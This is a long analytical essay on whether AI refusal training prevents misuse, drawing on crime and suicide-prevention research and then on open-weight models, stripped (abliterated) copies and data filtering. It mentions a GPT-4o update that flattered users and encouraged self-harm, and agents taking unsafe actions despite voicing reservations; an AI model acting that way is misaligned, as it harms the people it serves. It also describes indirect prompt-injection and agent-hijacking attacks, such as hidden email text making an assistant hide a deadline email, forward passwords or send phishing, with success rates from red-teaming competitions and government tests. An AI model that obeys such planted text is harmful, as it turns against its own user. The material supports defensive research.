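Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on refusals. But criminologists and public health researchers have spent about fifty years studying other barriers that are easy to get around. Some prevented a surprising amount of harm, while others mostly moved it elsewhere or stopped working within months.

### Why a weak barrier might work

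Situational crime prevention tries to make a particular offense harder or less attractive, without trying to change the people who might commit it. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), a report for the British Home Office, lists four aims: make the offense seem to take more effort, make it seem riskier, reduce the reward people expect from it, and remove their excuses.

The approach assumes that opportunity is itself a cause of crime. In the 1920s, researchers gave about 11,000 American children chances to cheat, lie and steal. Only a few resisted every temptation, and a child who was dishonest in one setting was often honest in another that was only slightly different. If behavior depends this much on the situation, a small change to it could prevent some offenses altogether.

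Means restriction in suicide prevention is based on similar reasoning. It makes a lethal method harder to reach, because a person who can't use that method during a crisis may not turn to another.

The obvious objection to both approaches is displacement, where people who are blocked do something else instead. Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, in *Crime As Opportunity* (1976), argue that displacement depends on what the person wants. A burglar who finds an alarm on one house may break into the house next door, but is unlikely to start robbing banks, which takes a team and carries much greater risks. On this view, people switch readily only when the alternative serves the same purpose and is about as easy.

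### Household gas and paracetamol

In 1958, 5,298 people in England and Wales died by suicide, and about half of them used household gas, which then contained a lot of carbon monoxide. Over the next two decades, suppliers changed how they made gas and later replaced it with natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide. By 1977, gas accounted for only 8 of 3,944 suicides, according to Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew's figures, which Felson and Clarke reproduce.

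The yearly figures give a rough idea of how many people switched methods. Between 1963, when suicides peaked, and 1977, gas suicides fell by 2,360 and suicides by all other methods rose by 590. Even if switching caused that entire rise, it offset only a quarter of the fall. Suicides by other methods had also risen by 685 between 1958 and 1963, when gas suicides fell by only 269, so something other than switching was probably pushing them up.

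*Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, by Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, found that a rise in fatal drug overdoses partly offset the benefit of safer gas among women and younger men. In Scotland and the Netherlands, the overall suicide rate was rising as gas became safer. Clarke and Mayhew's 1989 note, also called *Crime as Opportunity*, considered whether that rise had hidden the benefit there.

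The gas case is good evidence that many people don't switch to another method of suicide, even when others remain available. It is often used to argue for weak barriers, but removing the carbon monoxide made one method almost impossible, so the case is much weaker evidence that a minor inconvenience would have had the same effect.

Limits on packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller, are a better test of whether inconvenience deters people. Since September 1998, Britain has limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops, but customers can still buy more at a second shop. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, reports a 43 percent reduction in paracetamol suicides in England and Wales. The raw count fell further, from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009. The rate of suicide by other methods barely changed, so there was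 little sign that people switched to them.

Researchers disagree about how much of this fall the limits caused. In *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, Buckley and Gunnell (2007) point out that annual deaths from paracetamol poisoning averaged 212 before the change and 154 after it. They were responding to Morgan and colleagues, who, in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, compared the same deaths with other trends in fatal poisoning and found little evidence that the limits were responsible. Deaths from other medicines and poisons were falling too, so paracetamol deaths might have fallen anyway.

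Scotland had the same paracetamol pack limits but didn't see the same benefits, according to *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol*, which compares the British and Irish rules. The most recent overview, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* by Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), covers 20 systematic reviews and 179 studies. It concludes that pack limits reduced hospital admissions for self-poisoning but had mixed effects on deaths. The evidence is strongest for physical barriers at places where people jump. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews critically low in quality.

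If pack limits do work, it is probably because many overdoses are impulsive. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* cites interviews in which most patients had thought about the overdose only very briefly beforehand and had often taken tablets already in the house. Smaller packs leave fewer tablets at hand at those moments, though someone with time to plan can easily get more. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study, also supports smaller packs to limit impulsive overdoses, but suggests they are unlikely to stop people from overdosing again.

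### A warning on the screen

Some barriers consist only of words. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022) set up a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. They randomly split 528 men aged 18 to 32 who tried to enter the site into three groups. One group went straight to the landing page. Another first saw a written warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and the third saw the same warning with an animation.

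Sixty percent of the men who saw no warning tried to enter from the landing page, compared with 43 percent of those who saw the text and 38 percent of those who saw the animation. If the groups were equal in size, at 176 men each, about 106 tried to enter without a warning, 76 with the text and 67 with the animation. The warning didn't block anyone, so the men who stopped could have continued with one click.

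An earlier trial, *Effects of automated messages on internet users* by Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, tested warnings on 419 people who tried to visit a site that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. The researchers used this as a stand-in for real abuse material, which they couldn't ethically offer. CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime prevention programs, lists such warnings as effective based on the two trials.

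Random assignment makes these trials stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of gas or paracetamol, which compared periods before and after a change. But the main outcome was whether a man continued to one particular site. A man who left could have found similar material elsewhere a minute later and still counted as deterred. Men who want such material badly might also respond differently from men who clicked on an advertisement out of curiosity.

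### Locks on new cars only

British manufacturers began fitting steering locks to all new cars in January 1971, but older cars stayed as they were. Mayhew and colleagues took samples of up to 920 cars stolen in London in 1969 and 1973. Cars no more than three years old made up 20.9 percent of the thefts sampled from 1969 and 5.1 percent of those from 1973, although their share of cars on the road had grown slightly.

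The locks clearly protected the cars that had them. But the risk to older cars nearly doubled, and car theft in London was about 80 percent higher in 1974 than in 1970. Mayhew and colleagues concluded that the locks had probably redirected some thieves to older cars, and that to benefit the public, a measure had to protect a "whole class of property" at once. London still had around 1.2 million cars without locks, so thieves could easily find one.

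West Germany had required steering column locks on both old and new cars by mid-1962. Mayhew and colleagues reported that car theft fell by more than 60 percent there, but Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, found that the earlier statistics had included motorcycles and the later ones had not. Thefts of all motor vehicles fell by 20 percent between 1960 and 1963. The theft rate then kept falling for several years as more vehicles came onto the road, though thieves increasingly took mopeds and motorcycles.

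The British locks did better over the long run, as older cars without them were scrapped. Between 1980 and 1990 the rate of car theft rose by only about a fifth, while the rate of theft from cars roughly doubled, though Webb thinks this was partly because people reported more thefts. The share of stolen cars that owners never got back also grew. Webb takes this as a sign that the locks deterred people who took a car for a joyride or a trip home, but did less to stop people who stole cars for profit. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a Home Office report, says that the locks "checked rather than halted" rising crime, and gives more credit to the electronic immobilizers that came later.

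Farrell and Brown (2015) found the same difference between casual and professional thieves for car security in general. Better security reduced joyriding faster than theft for resale, and crime fell disproportionately among adolescents, which suggests that novices give up more easily. Attempted thefts fell later than completed ones, so offenders may have kept trying for a while before quitting.

Britain's motorcycle helmet law deterred casual thieves, although it was not meant to prevent theft. Riders had to wear helmets from June 1973. In the following year, thefts of motorcycles and other two-wheelers in London fell by 24 percent, while thefts of other vehicles rose by 35 percent. A thief who planned ahead only had to bring a helmet, but Mayhew and colleagues suggest that anyone who took a motorcycle on the spur of the moment without one was now easy to spot.

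### Ingredients for methamphetamine

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price tripled and purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. Property and violent crime didn't fall substantially.

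The price was back to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were approaching their old levels within eighteen months. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who call the intervention possibly the US drug agency's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. They attribute it to the small number of suppliers who controlled the ingredients.

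Later controls targeted individual buyers, and many states restricted sales of cold medicines that people could turn into methamphetamine. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these laws reduced the number of methamphetamine labs in a state by 36 percent, but finds no evidence that people used less of the drug. The reduction may still be worthwhile, because labs are dangerous to live near. But anyone who judged the laws only by the number of labs would have greatly overestimated their effect on drug use.

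### How often people switch

The largest body of evidence on displacement comes from evaluations of crime prevention projects. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations that had looked for displacement or made it possible to look for it. They found displacement in 26 percent of the 574 observations in these evaluations.

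The 26 percent is the share of observations that showed displacement, not the share of blocked offenses that happened elsewhere. An observation counted whether displacement was slight or nearly complete, and one project could contribute several. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* adds that the reviewers recorded evidence "consistent with" displacement, and recommends treating the numbers as a general guide. Displacement is also easy to miss, because an evaluator has to guess where the offenders went.

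A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of larger areas and also found that displacement was uncommon. Sometimes crime even falls in places that the measure didn't cover. Felson and Clarke think this is because offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches.

Displacement is therefore far from inevitable, and critics of refusals can't assume that everyone who meets one will go elsewhere. But an average across car parks, bus stations and housing estates is a poor guide to software, because an offender stopped by a steering lock or a street patrol has to find another car or street, while someone refused by one model can open another on the same computer.

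### Refusals and impulsive misuse

The cases suggest that a weak barrier works when the harmful acts are mostly impulsive, no equally good substitute is nearby, and people face the barrier again each time they try.

None of the crime and suicide research is about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point when they say alignment creates friction for casual threat actors, but applying these three conditions to refusals is still an inference.

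Refusals fit the impulsiveness condition fairly well, at least for casual misusers. Like the warning on the fake website, a refusal reaches people when they ask, and they don't have to know about it in advance. It also does more than the warning, because it withholds the help instead of just advising against it.

A refusal is weaker than the warning in one respect. The warning told men that they might be breaking the law, which made the act seem riskier. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can be fairly confident that nobody else will see the request, so a refusal does little to make it seem risky. The refusal mostly adds effort, though it may also remove an excuse, since the person can no longer claim not to have known the request was harmful.

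The barrier also has to last longer than the impulse. Rewording a request takes a few seconds, which is too short for most anger to pass. Setting up a model with its refusals removed may take a beginner an hour or more the first time, and many people will have calmed down or lost interest by then. Refusals should therefore work best against people who can't get an answer by rewording and have no other compliant model at hand. In the pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, claiming to be doing research was often enough to get an answer, which suggests that this group is smaller than it could be.

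Repeated attempts don't prove that a refusal has failed, however. If Farrell and Brown are right about car thieves, some people try several times before they give up. A company that counted only reworded requests would not see that these people gave up.

### Substitutes for a model that refuses

Refusals fit the condition about substitutes less well, because a user can choose a different model for the same purpose. One developer's refusal training is rather like a lock fitted to one make of car. If many people know that DeepSeek's models refuse less than Reflection AI's, stricter training at Reflection will send some misusers to DeepSeek.

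Germany's experience suggests that developers have to improve together. That would close off other intact models, the easiest substitutes, but not stripped ones. In Britain, cars without locks became scarcer each year as they wore out, whereas stripped models don't wear out and people keep making more. Old stripped models fall behind in quality, so a misuser who wants the best available help has to wait for someone to strip the latest model, though that may not take long.

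Someone who is refused help with a threatening message can write it themselves in a minute, so a refusal probably prevents few threats unless it makes the person think again. Refusals should do more to prevent misuse that most people can't easily manage alone, such as writing a convincing scam in a foreign language or making a hundred fake reviews that all sound different. Supporters of refusal training who cite angry messages as the typical case of casual misuse may have chosen one of their weaker examples.

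A model that declines to discuss self-harm methods doesn't remove any of them, whereas safer gas removed one from people's homes. The person can also use a search engine. The suicide research supports the general idea that crises pass and that small obstacles can matter, but it doesn't show that withholding information has the same kind of effect as removing the means. The evidence on gas and tablets also doesn't show how much a kind reply helps.

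### Why a shared stripped copy matters so much

The analogy is weakest when it comes to repeated attempts. Someone who buys paracetamol meets the pack limit on every visit to a shop, and a car thief has to deal with the lock on every new car. People keep meeting refusals only while they use an intact model. Once someone installs a version with the refusals removed, the barrier is gone for every later request. One person can also remove much of the barrier for everyone else by sharing that version for free.

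To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 people are each tempted to misuse a model ten times in a year, and a refusal deters 30 percent of them each time. If they all met a refusal every time, refusals would prevent 300 of the 1,000 acts.

Now suppose that everyone who isn't put off installs a stripped model and uses it from then on. Refusals prevent 30 acts on the first occasion but only 9 on the second, because 30 people are still using an intact model. By the end of the year they have prevented about 43 acts, roughly a seventh of what they would have prevented otherwise.

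The second version is deliberately pessimistic, because many people who aren't put off will reword the request or give up on AI, and they will meet a refusal again next time. But if each person is tempted only once, the barrier prevents 30 acts out of 100 in both versions. A permanent way around the barrier therefore greatly weakens its effect on repeated misuse but has little impact on its effect on one-off misuse.

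The methamphetamine comparison is discouraging. Producers had to buy more ingredients for each batch, so they repeatedly faced the controls on those ingredients, yet the supply of the drug recovered within months. Someone who downloads a model can keep using it without ever needing another copy. A few people make most of the copies with refusal training removed, so the supply is concentrated, as the supply of ingredients was in 1995, but stopping those people wouldn't affect the copies that others already have.

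A shared copy doesn't remove the barrier completely, because each person still has to find it and get it running. But stripped models have become much easier to install in a few years, whereas pack limits are roughly as inconvenient as they were in 1998. Even a good measurement of how many people refusals deter could therefore soon be out of date.

### Which misuse resembles which case

The misuse most like the cases where barriers worked is a single impulsive act by someone who is using whatever assistant is already open and couldn't easily do the same thing without it. Examples include a student who wants a humiliating sexual story about a classmate or a fake medical certificate before an exam, and a customer who tries to get a shop's chatbot to produce something abusive for fun. These people have little reason to install anything, and many will probably never want the same kind of help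 again.

Habitual fraud looks much more like car theft for profit. Someone who runs scams every day can spend an afternoon setting up a model with its refusals removed and then use it for months, just as professional thieves had good reason to learn how to get past a lock. People who make sexual abuse images of children are in a similar position. Refusals are likely to delay both groups once and then have almost no effect.

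None of the three conditions holds for a planned attack. The attacker isn't acting on a passing impulse, can choose between several models, and needs to get past the refusals only once. Some attackers are less organized, and a refusal might discourage them. But the research on gas, tablets and warnings gives little reason to count on this, because those barriers worked mainly on people who hadn't planned ahead.

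## Accidents and misbehaving agents: protection for users who leave the model intact

The argument from default protection is about users who don't want to remove a model's refusals, such as a company that sorts its email with an open-weight model or a teenager talking to a homework app. Research on crime and suicide prevention, by contrast, mostly concerns people who want to get past a barrier. In the earlier calculation, *m* stood for the share of harm that comes from people who remove the refusals. For accidents and attacks on the user, *m* is close to zero, because users would gain nothing by removing the refusals.

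Their safety depends on how well the intact model behaves, and refusing harmful requests is only part of that.

### Refusals and three other trained behaviors

A refusal concerns what the user asks for. Developers can also train three other behaviors that people often lump together with refusals.

Someone in crisis who mentions wanting to die may not have asked for anything a model could refuse. They need a kind reply that doesn't encourage suicide and points them to help.

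Another is ignoring instructions planted by someone else. This matters mainly for agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act, for example by sending email or running code. An agent that summarizes an inbox has to read every message, and one may contain an instruction to forward the user's passwords. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* uses the second term.

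The last is declining to take an action that would be hard to undo, or checking with the user first. A user who asks an agent to free up disk space wants it to delete files, but probably not the only copy of the family photos.

A refusal goes against what the user wants at that moment, but the other behaviors mostly serve the user. Even Hartford, who thinks a model on his own computer should obey him, presumably doesn't want it to follow every instruction in the emails he receives.

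A person who plants instructions in an email, like someone attacking a shop's chatbot, can't remove the refusal training from the victim's model. But if they know which model the victim uses, open weights let them download it and test thousands of messages in private until one works.

### How often agents follow planted instructions

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. In one part of the evaluation, agents in a simulated environment encountered malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as the US frontier models. Hijacked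 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

Press accounts of the full report suggest that the absolute rates behind this ratio were also high. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for US models. *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review) reports phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts on DeepSeek V3.1 and in none on the leading US model.

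The US government had an interest in this result, and its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that American AI dominates. But a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan also found large differences between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tools such as shopping or home automation software, 15 involved programming, and 8 had the agent operate a computer through its screen.

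In each scenario, the participant controlled part of a single email, file or web page. The text they planted there had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. In one example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline.

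Participants hijacked every model. They succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are closed. The rate for the open-weight Kimi K2 was 4.8 percent. Dziemian and colleagues then replayed a selection of more than 2,000 successful attacks against all the models. These worked 53 percent of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and 2.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5.

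Open-weight models were generally less robust, but openness doesn't seem to be the cause. The model that did worst in the competition was closed, and Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier did almost as badly as Qwen3 VL in the replay, at 51 percent. General ability doesn't explain much either. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score around 85 percent on GPQA, but their hijacking rates were far apart. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more. (Several of the companies whose models took part also helped to design the scenarios, although participants didn't know which model they were attacking.)

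These differences grow when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent and succeeds at the model's average rate in the competition, an attacker who plants 20 emails would have about a 10 percent chance of hijacking an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 at least once, and about a 63 percent chance with Kimi K2. Real attackers would probably do worse, because the competition's participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger.

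An open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did much better in CAISI's tests the following year. For *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers planted attacks with four malicious goals in emails, calendar events and documents. They started with 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one for each model, goal and route. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

Known attacks are also the ones that a developer is most likely to have trained against, and CAISI has itself advised testers to adapt their attacks to new systems and to make repeated attempts. When its software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. This second test covered only one goal and one route, and the closed models had their developers' additional safeguards switched on. (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's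 Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the same summer, focused on that model's hacking ability.)

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding any filters, so the resistance it measured came from the model. A company with no security staff would get the same resistance by using the model unmodified. This is some of the best evidence that training can protect users who leave the model intact, even when anyone could undo that training.

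### How OpenAI trained its open-weight models to rank instructions

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by their source. System messages rank highest, followed by messages from the company that built the product, messages from the user, the model's own earlier messages, and finally the output of tools, such as a web page the model has opened. OpenAI collected examples in which system, company and user messages conflicted, and trained the models to follow the higher-ranked one. If the ranking works as intended, the model won't follow instructions on a web page that conflict with those of the person who asked it to read the page.

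OpenAI's published tests of this ranking cover attacks by users, not by web pages. In one, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to make it say so anyway. In others, the user tries to extract a password or the system message itself. The models' below-par results on these tests are a bad sign for agents, but they don't show how often a planted instruction would succeed. OpenAI points out that companies can train the models further to resist the attacks they encounter.

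### Actions that are hard to undo

Reflection AI's refusal training also covered dangerous actions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, some training tasks had the model use tools in situations where an action would be unsafe. An automated judge was given the earlier conversation and the unsafe action, and rewarded the model for refusing or redirecting.

This is a sensible way to prevent actions that no reasonable user would want. It fits the disk-space example less well, because that user does want the agent to delete files, and the best response is to ask which ones. The judge sorted responses into answers, refusals and redirections, so a question would presumably count as a redirection. A company can also have its software ask for confirmation before an agent deletes anything, which doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

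A test that looks only at what a model writes can miss unsafe actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of whether refusals carry over to agents, scores the actions themselves. It counts a response as compliance if the model expresses reservations but still takes the unsafe action.

A model can refuse far more often when answering questions than when carrying out tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, which were single questions, but none of its 10 longer tasks, which involved developing working attacks on software flaws. Only the questions stated a malicious purpose, so the wording may explain the difference better than the move from talking to acting. Defenders also develop such attacks, and a model that refused to help would be less useful to a company like Hugging Face.

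### People in crisis

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged self-harm, a clear case of a model responding badly to vulnerable people. More refusals would not necessarily have prevented this. If a user says they have decided to stop taking their medication but asks for nothing, the model has no request to refuse, and the important thing is whether its reply encourages them.

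If an open-weight model had the same flaw, its developer could publish a corrected version, but apps built on the old version would keep the flaw until their makers switched. Getting crisis responses right before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, even though anyone can remove them with further training.

Reflection's main safety test wouldn't measure this well, because it scores a flat refusal and a redirection to something safer as equally good, even though they are very different to a person in distress.

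OpenAI's results for health conversations also suggest that a model can be good at refusing without being good at helping. Its two open-weight models were about equally good at refusing standard disallowed requests. But on HealthBench, which scores answers in realistic health conversations, the larger model scored 57.6 and the smaller one 42.5, and on the most difficult conversations they scored 30.0 and 10.8. HealthBench doesn't specifically test crisis responses, but the smaller model, which runs on an ordinary laptop, probably handles distress less well than the larger one.

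### Losing safeguards by accident

Many companies modify open-weight models for innocent reasons. They usually do this by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a bank's past conversations with its customers. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues cite that study alongside research on deliberate tampering.

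A likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning examples nearly always show a model doing what the user asked. If a bank fine-tunes a model on 10,000 helpful answers about mortgages, none of them shows the model declining a request. Training on them can make the model more willing to answer everything, and the bank's checks won't reveal this because they test only whether the model can answer questions about mortgages.

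Refusals can weaken even when the developer is monitoring them. A late stage of Beam's training combined its safety training with its other skills and reversed about half of the gain in refusals. Reflection could detect this because it tracked the same measures across training stages. A bank that has never measured refusals would have no baseline for detecting a similar drop.

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly. Mistakes in packaging a model can also change how it behaves. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), which compared intact models with copies stripped of their refusals, describes one case. One copy came with an outdated prompt-formatting file that garbled the instructions at the start of every task, but its answers still looked normal. Fafuła found the fault by checking the exact text the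 model had received, then discarded the results and reran that part of the experiment.

A fault like this could be particularly harmful in a model such as gpt-oss, which relies on formatting to distinguish the user's words from text on a web page. If the formatting labels are wrong, the model may not rank instructions correctly, even though nobody has changed the weights.

One possible remedy is to mix safety examples into the new training data, and they may not need to be a large share of it. Safety examples made up 1.6 percent of the data in one stage of Beam's dedicated safety and alignment training, and safety tasks had a 5 percent weight in the next. For the bank's 10,000 examples, 1.6 percent would be 160. The share that suited Reflection may not suit a bank, and the examples should include harmless questions on sensitive subjects, or the model may start refusing too much.

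Repeating the safety tests after every change is the more dependable remedy because it catches problems whatever their cause. It is also becoming easier. Reflection said in November 2026 that it would release its safety tests within weeks, and Dziemian and colleagues have published the software for theirs and 95 of the attacks.

### What else changes when someone strips a model

Someone who strips a model because it refuses too much may expect the rest of its behavior to stay the same. Fafuła tested this on decisions unrelated to harmful requests, using an intact model from Google's Gemma family, another from Alibaba's Qwen family, and a stripped copy of each. All four received the same reports on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and had to bet on whether each share would rise or fall. Each model bet five times per company on each of 18 weekly sets of reports, for a total of 21,600 decisions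 across the four models.

The intact models never refused this task, so any difference in the stripped copies was a side effect. The stripped copies bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also gave longer justifications for their decisions and used fewer words that express uncertainty. Stated confidence rose by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Qwen and fell very slightly for Gemma. About 55 percent of the Qwen copy's bets were for one week, compared with 95 percent for the original. None of the four models predicted share prices well.

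This is a draft by a single independent researcher, and it covers only two model families, with both stripped copies from the same maker. Fafuła registered three main predictions in advance, of which only the one about optimism counts as confirmed. An earlier pilot had produced a striking result that disappeared in a cleaner comparison. The shift in optimism is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both families and for both large and medium-sized companies.

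Betting on shares is very different from deleting files or talking to someone in distress, so the experiment can't show whether stripped models are worse at either. But it gives businesses a reason not to assume that removing a model's refusals leaves the rest of its behavior unchanged. A firm that switched to a stripped model because the original kept declining legitimate work would need to test it as a new model.

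Whether models with their refusals removed are also easier to hijack is a separate question. *Behavior Beyond Text* compares unsafe actions on the same 200 harmful requests before and after the removal, but these requests come from the user, not from a planted message. Such comparisons can also mislead, because one model's output became incoherent after the removal and its result reflected lost ability rather than better safety. A hijacking test could mislead in the same way, since an agent that no longer works properly won't carry out many planted instructions either.

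### Whether refusals deserve the credit

A critic of refusal training can accept all of this and reply that it supports training other behaviors. Agents should resist planted instructions and think before they delete things, and chatbots should treat distressed people well, but none of this requires a model to refuse its own user's requests. If developers can train these behaviors without training refusals, the benefits of these behaviors don't count in favor of refusal training.

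The evidence suggests that developers can, to a considerable extent, train refusal of harmful requests and resistance to hijacking separately. gpt-oss resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini but was worse at deciding which instructions take priority. GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack in CAISI's tests, although it never refused the attack-development tasks and answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did. Meta trained an open-weight model, SecAlign, specifically to resist planted instructions, but participants in the competition also hijacked it.

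Some evidence points the other way. DeepSeek's R1-0528 was easy to hijack, and it also complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for US models. The two weaknesses may have a common cause inside the model, or DeepSeek may have put little work into preventing either one, which would explain the results just as well.

Refusal training probably helps most against planted instructions that are obviously harmful. A model that has learned not to write phishing emails for its user may also decline when a web page tells it to write one. The training helps much less against an instruction to open the garage door or mark an email as read, because a user might reasonably ask for either. Dziemian and colleagues chose actions related to what the agent was already doing, so refusal training would probably have prevented few of their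 attacks.

Researchers could measure the overlap by running the same hijacking test on an intact model and on a copy that has had its refusals removed but still works properly. If the copy followed more of the obviously harmful instructions but no more of the ordinary-looking ones, refusals would explain part of the intact model's resistance to hijacking. If it followed no more of either kind, the critic would be right about agents.

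The objection is weaker for chatbots. When a teenager asks for methods of self-harm, a good crisis response includes declining to provide them. A shop's chatbot should also decline when a customer tries to get it to produce abuse. For agents, most of the protection seems to come from other training, so it shouldn't be counted as a benefit of refusal training. But a developer that already writes examples and builds tests for planted instructions has done much of the work that refusal training needs, so it would save little effort by leaving refusals out.

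## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model instead

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where anyone who removes the refusals can get at it. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from learning that knowledge in the first place. In small models, filtering has kept out knowledge of biological threats more durably than most safeguards that developers add later. But many harms depend on knowledge that no developer would want to leave out, so filtering can't replace refusals altogether.

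### How to screen training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models that knew about most subjects but very little about biological threats. They designed a two-stage screening process.

The first stage was a keyword search. An existing language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on topics related to biological threats. The search flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. About 92 percent of documents were not flagged, so the slower second stage had to check only the remaining 8 percent.

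Keywords can flag harmless documents, since a hospital's advice on washing hands might easily contain two of them. Therefore, in the second stage, a small model trained on nearly 200,000 labeled examples reads each flagged document and estimates how likely it is to cover the unwanted topics. Documents that score above a chosen threshold are dropped from the training data. The whole screening took about a day and a half on 80 data-center chips.

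O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They trained one model on all the data. For the strictest filter, they skipped the second stage and dropped every document flagged by the first. This removed 8.4 percent of the main dataset and 9.4 percent of a smaller, higher-quality dataset used at the end of training. A milder filter applied the second stage to the smaller dataset and removed 5 percent of it.

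The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. A model could score 46 percent by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 percent by guessing randomly. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version of the test in which the model couldn't compare the options.

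The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, though by less than the best methods applied after pretraining did. The researchers saw no decline in common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge of subjects outside biology.

### How long the ignorance lasts

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the weights, on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

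Filtering also kept working after further training that wasn't meant to undo it. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on general text unrelated to biology, the filtered ones learned nothing about biological threats, while an alternative safeguard quickly stopped working. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its mortgage conversations might accidentally weaken the model's refusals, but it is very unlikely to teach the model about pathogens.

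O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't very much, since anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be the bigger obstacle. The benchmark and document collections they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though the material is fairly harmless. Dangerous material would take rarer expertise to assemble, although nobody knows how good it would have to be.

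Later results are mixed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Restoring that knowledge to a 1-billion-parameter model then took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage measured for the *Deep Ignorance* models can disappear or reverse under other test conditions, though they think filtering may still be useful.

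The 10,000-step result is therefore best read as the outcome of one set of tests on one small model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might work better than theirs.

### When the information is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had read the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model would.

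This matters because many people now use models that can search the web or read files. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a model probably adds little uplift, since anyone who can give it a search tool can also search for themselves. That seems right for finding a single fact in an abstract, but less convincing for finding twenty technical papers, working out which matter and explaining them to a beginner, because the beginner couldn't do that alone.

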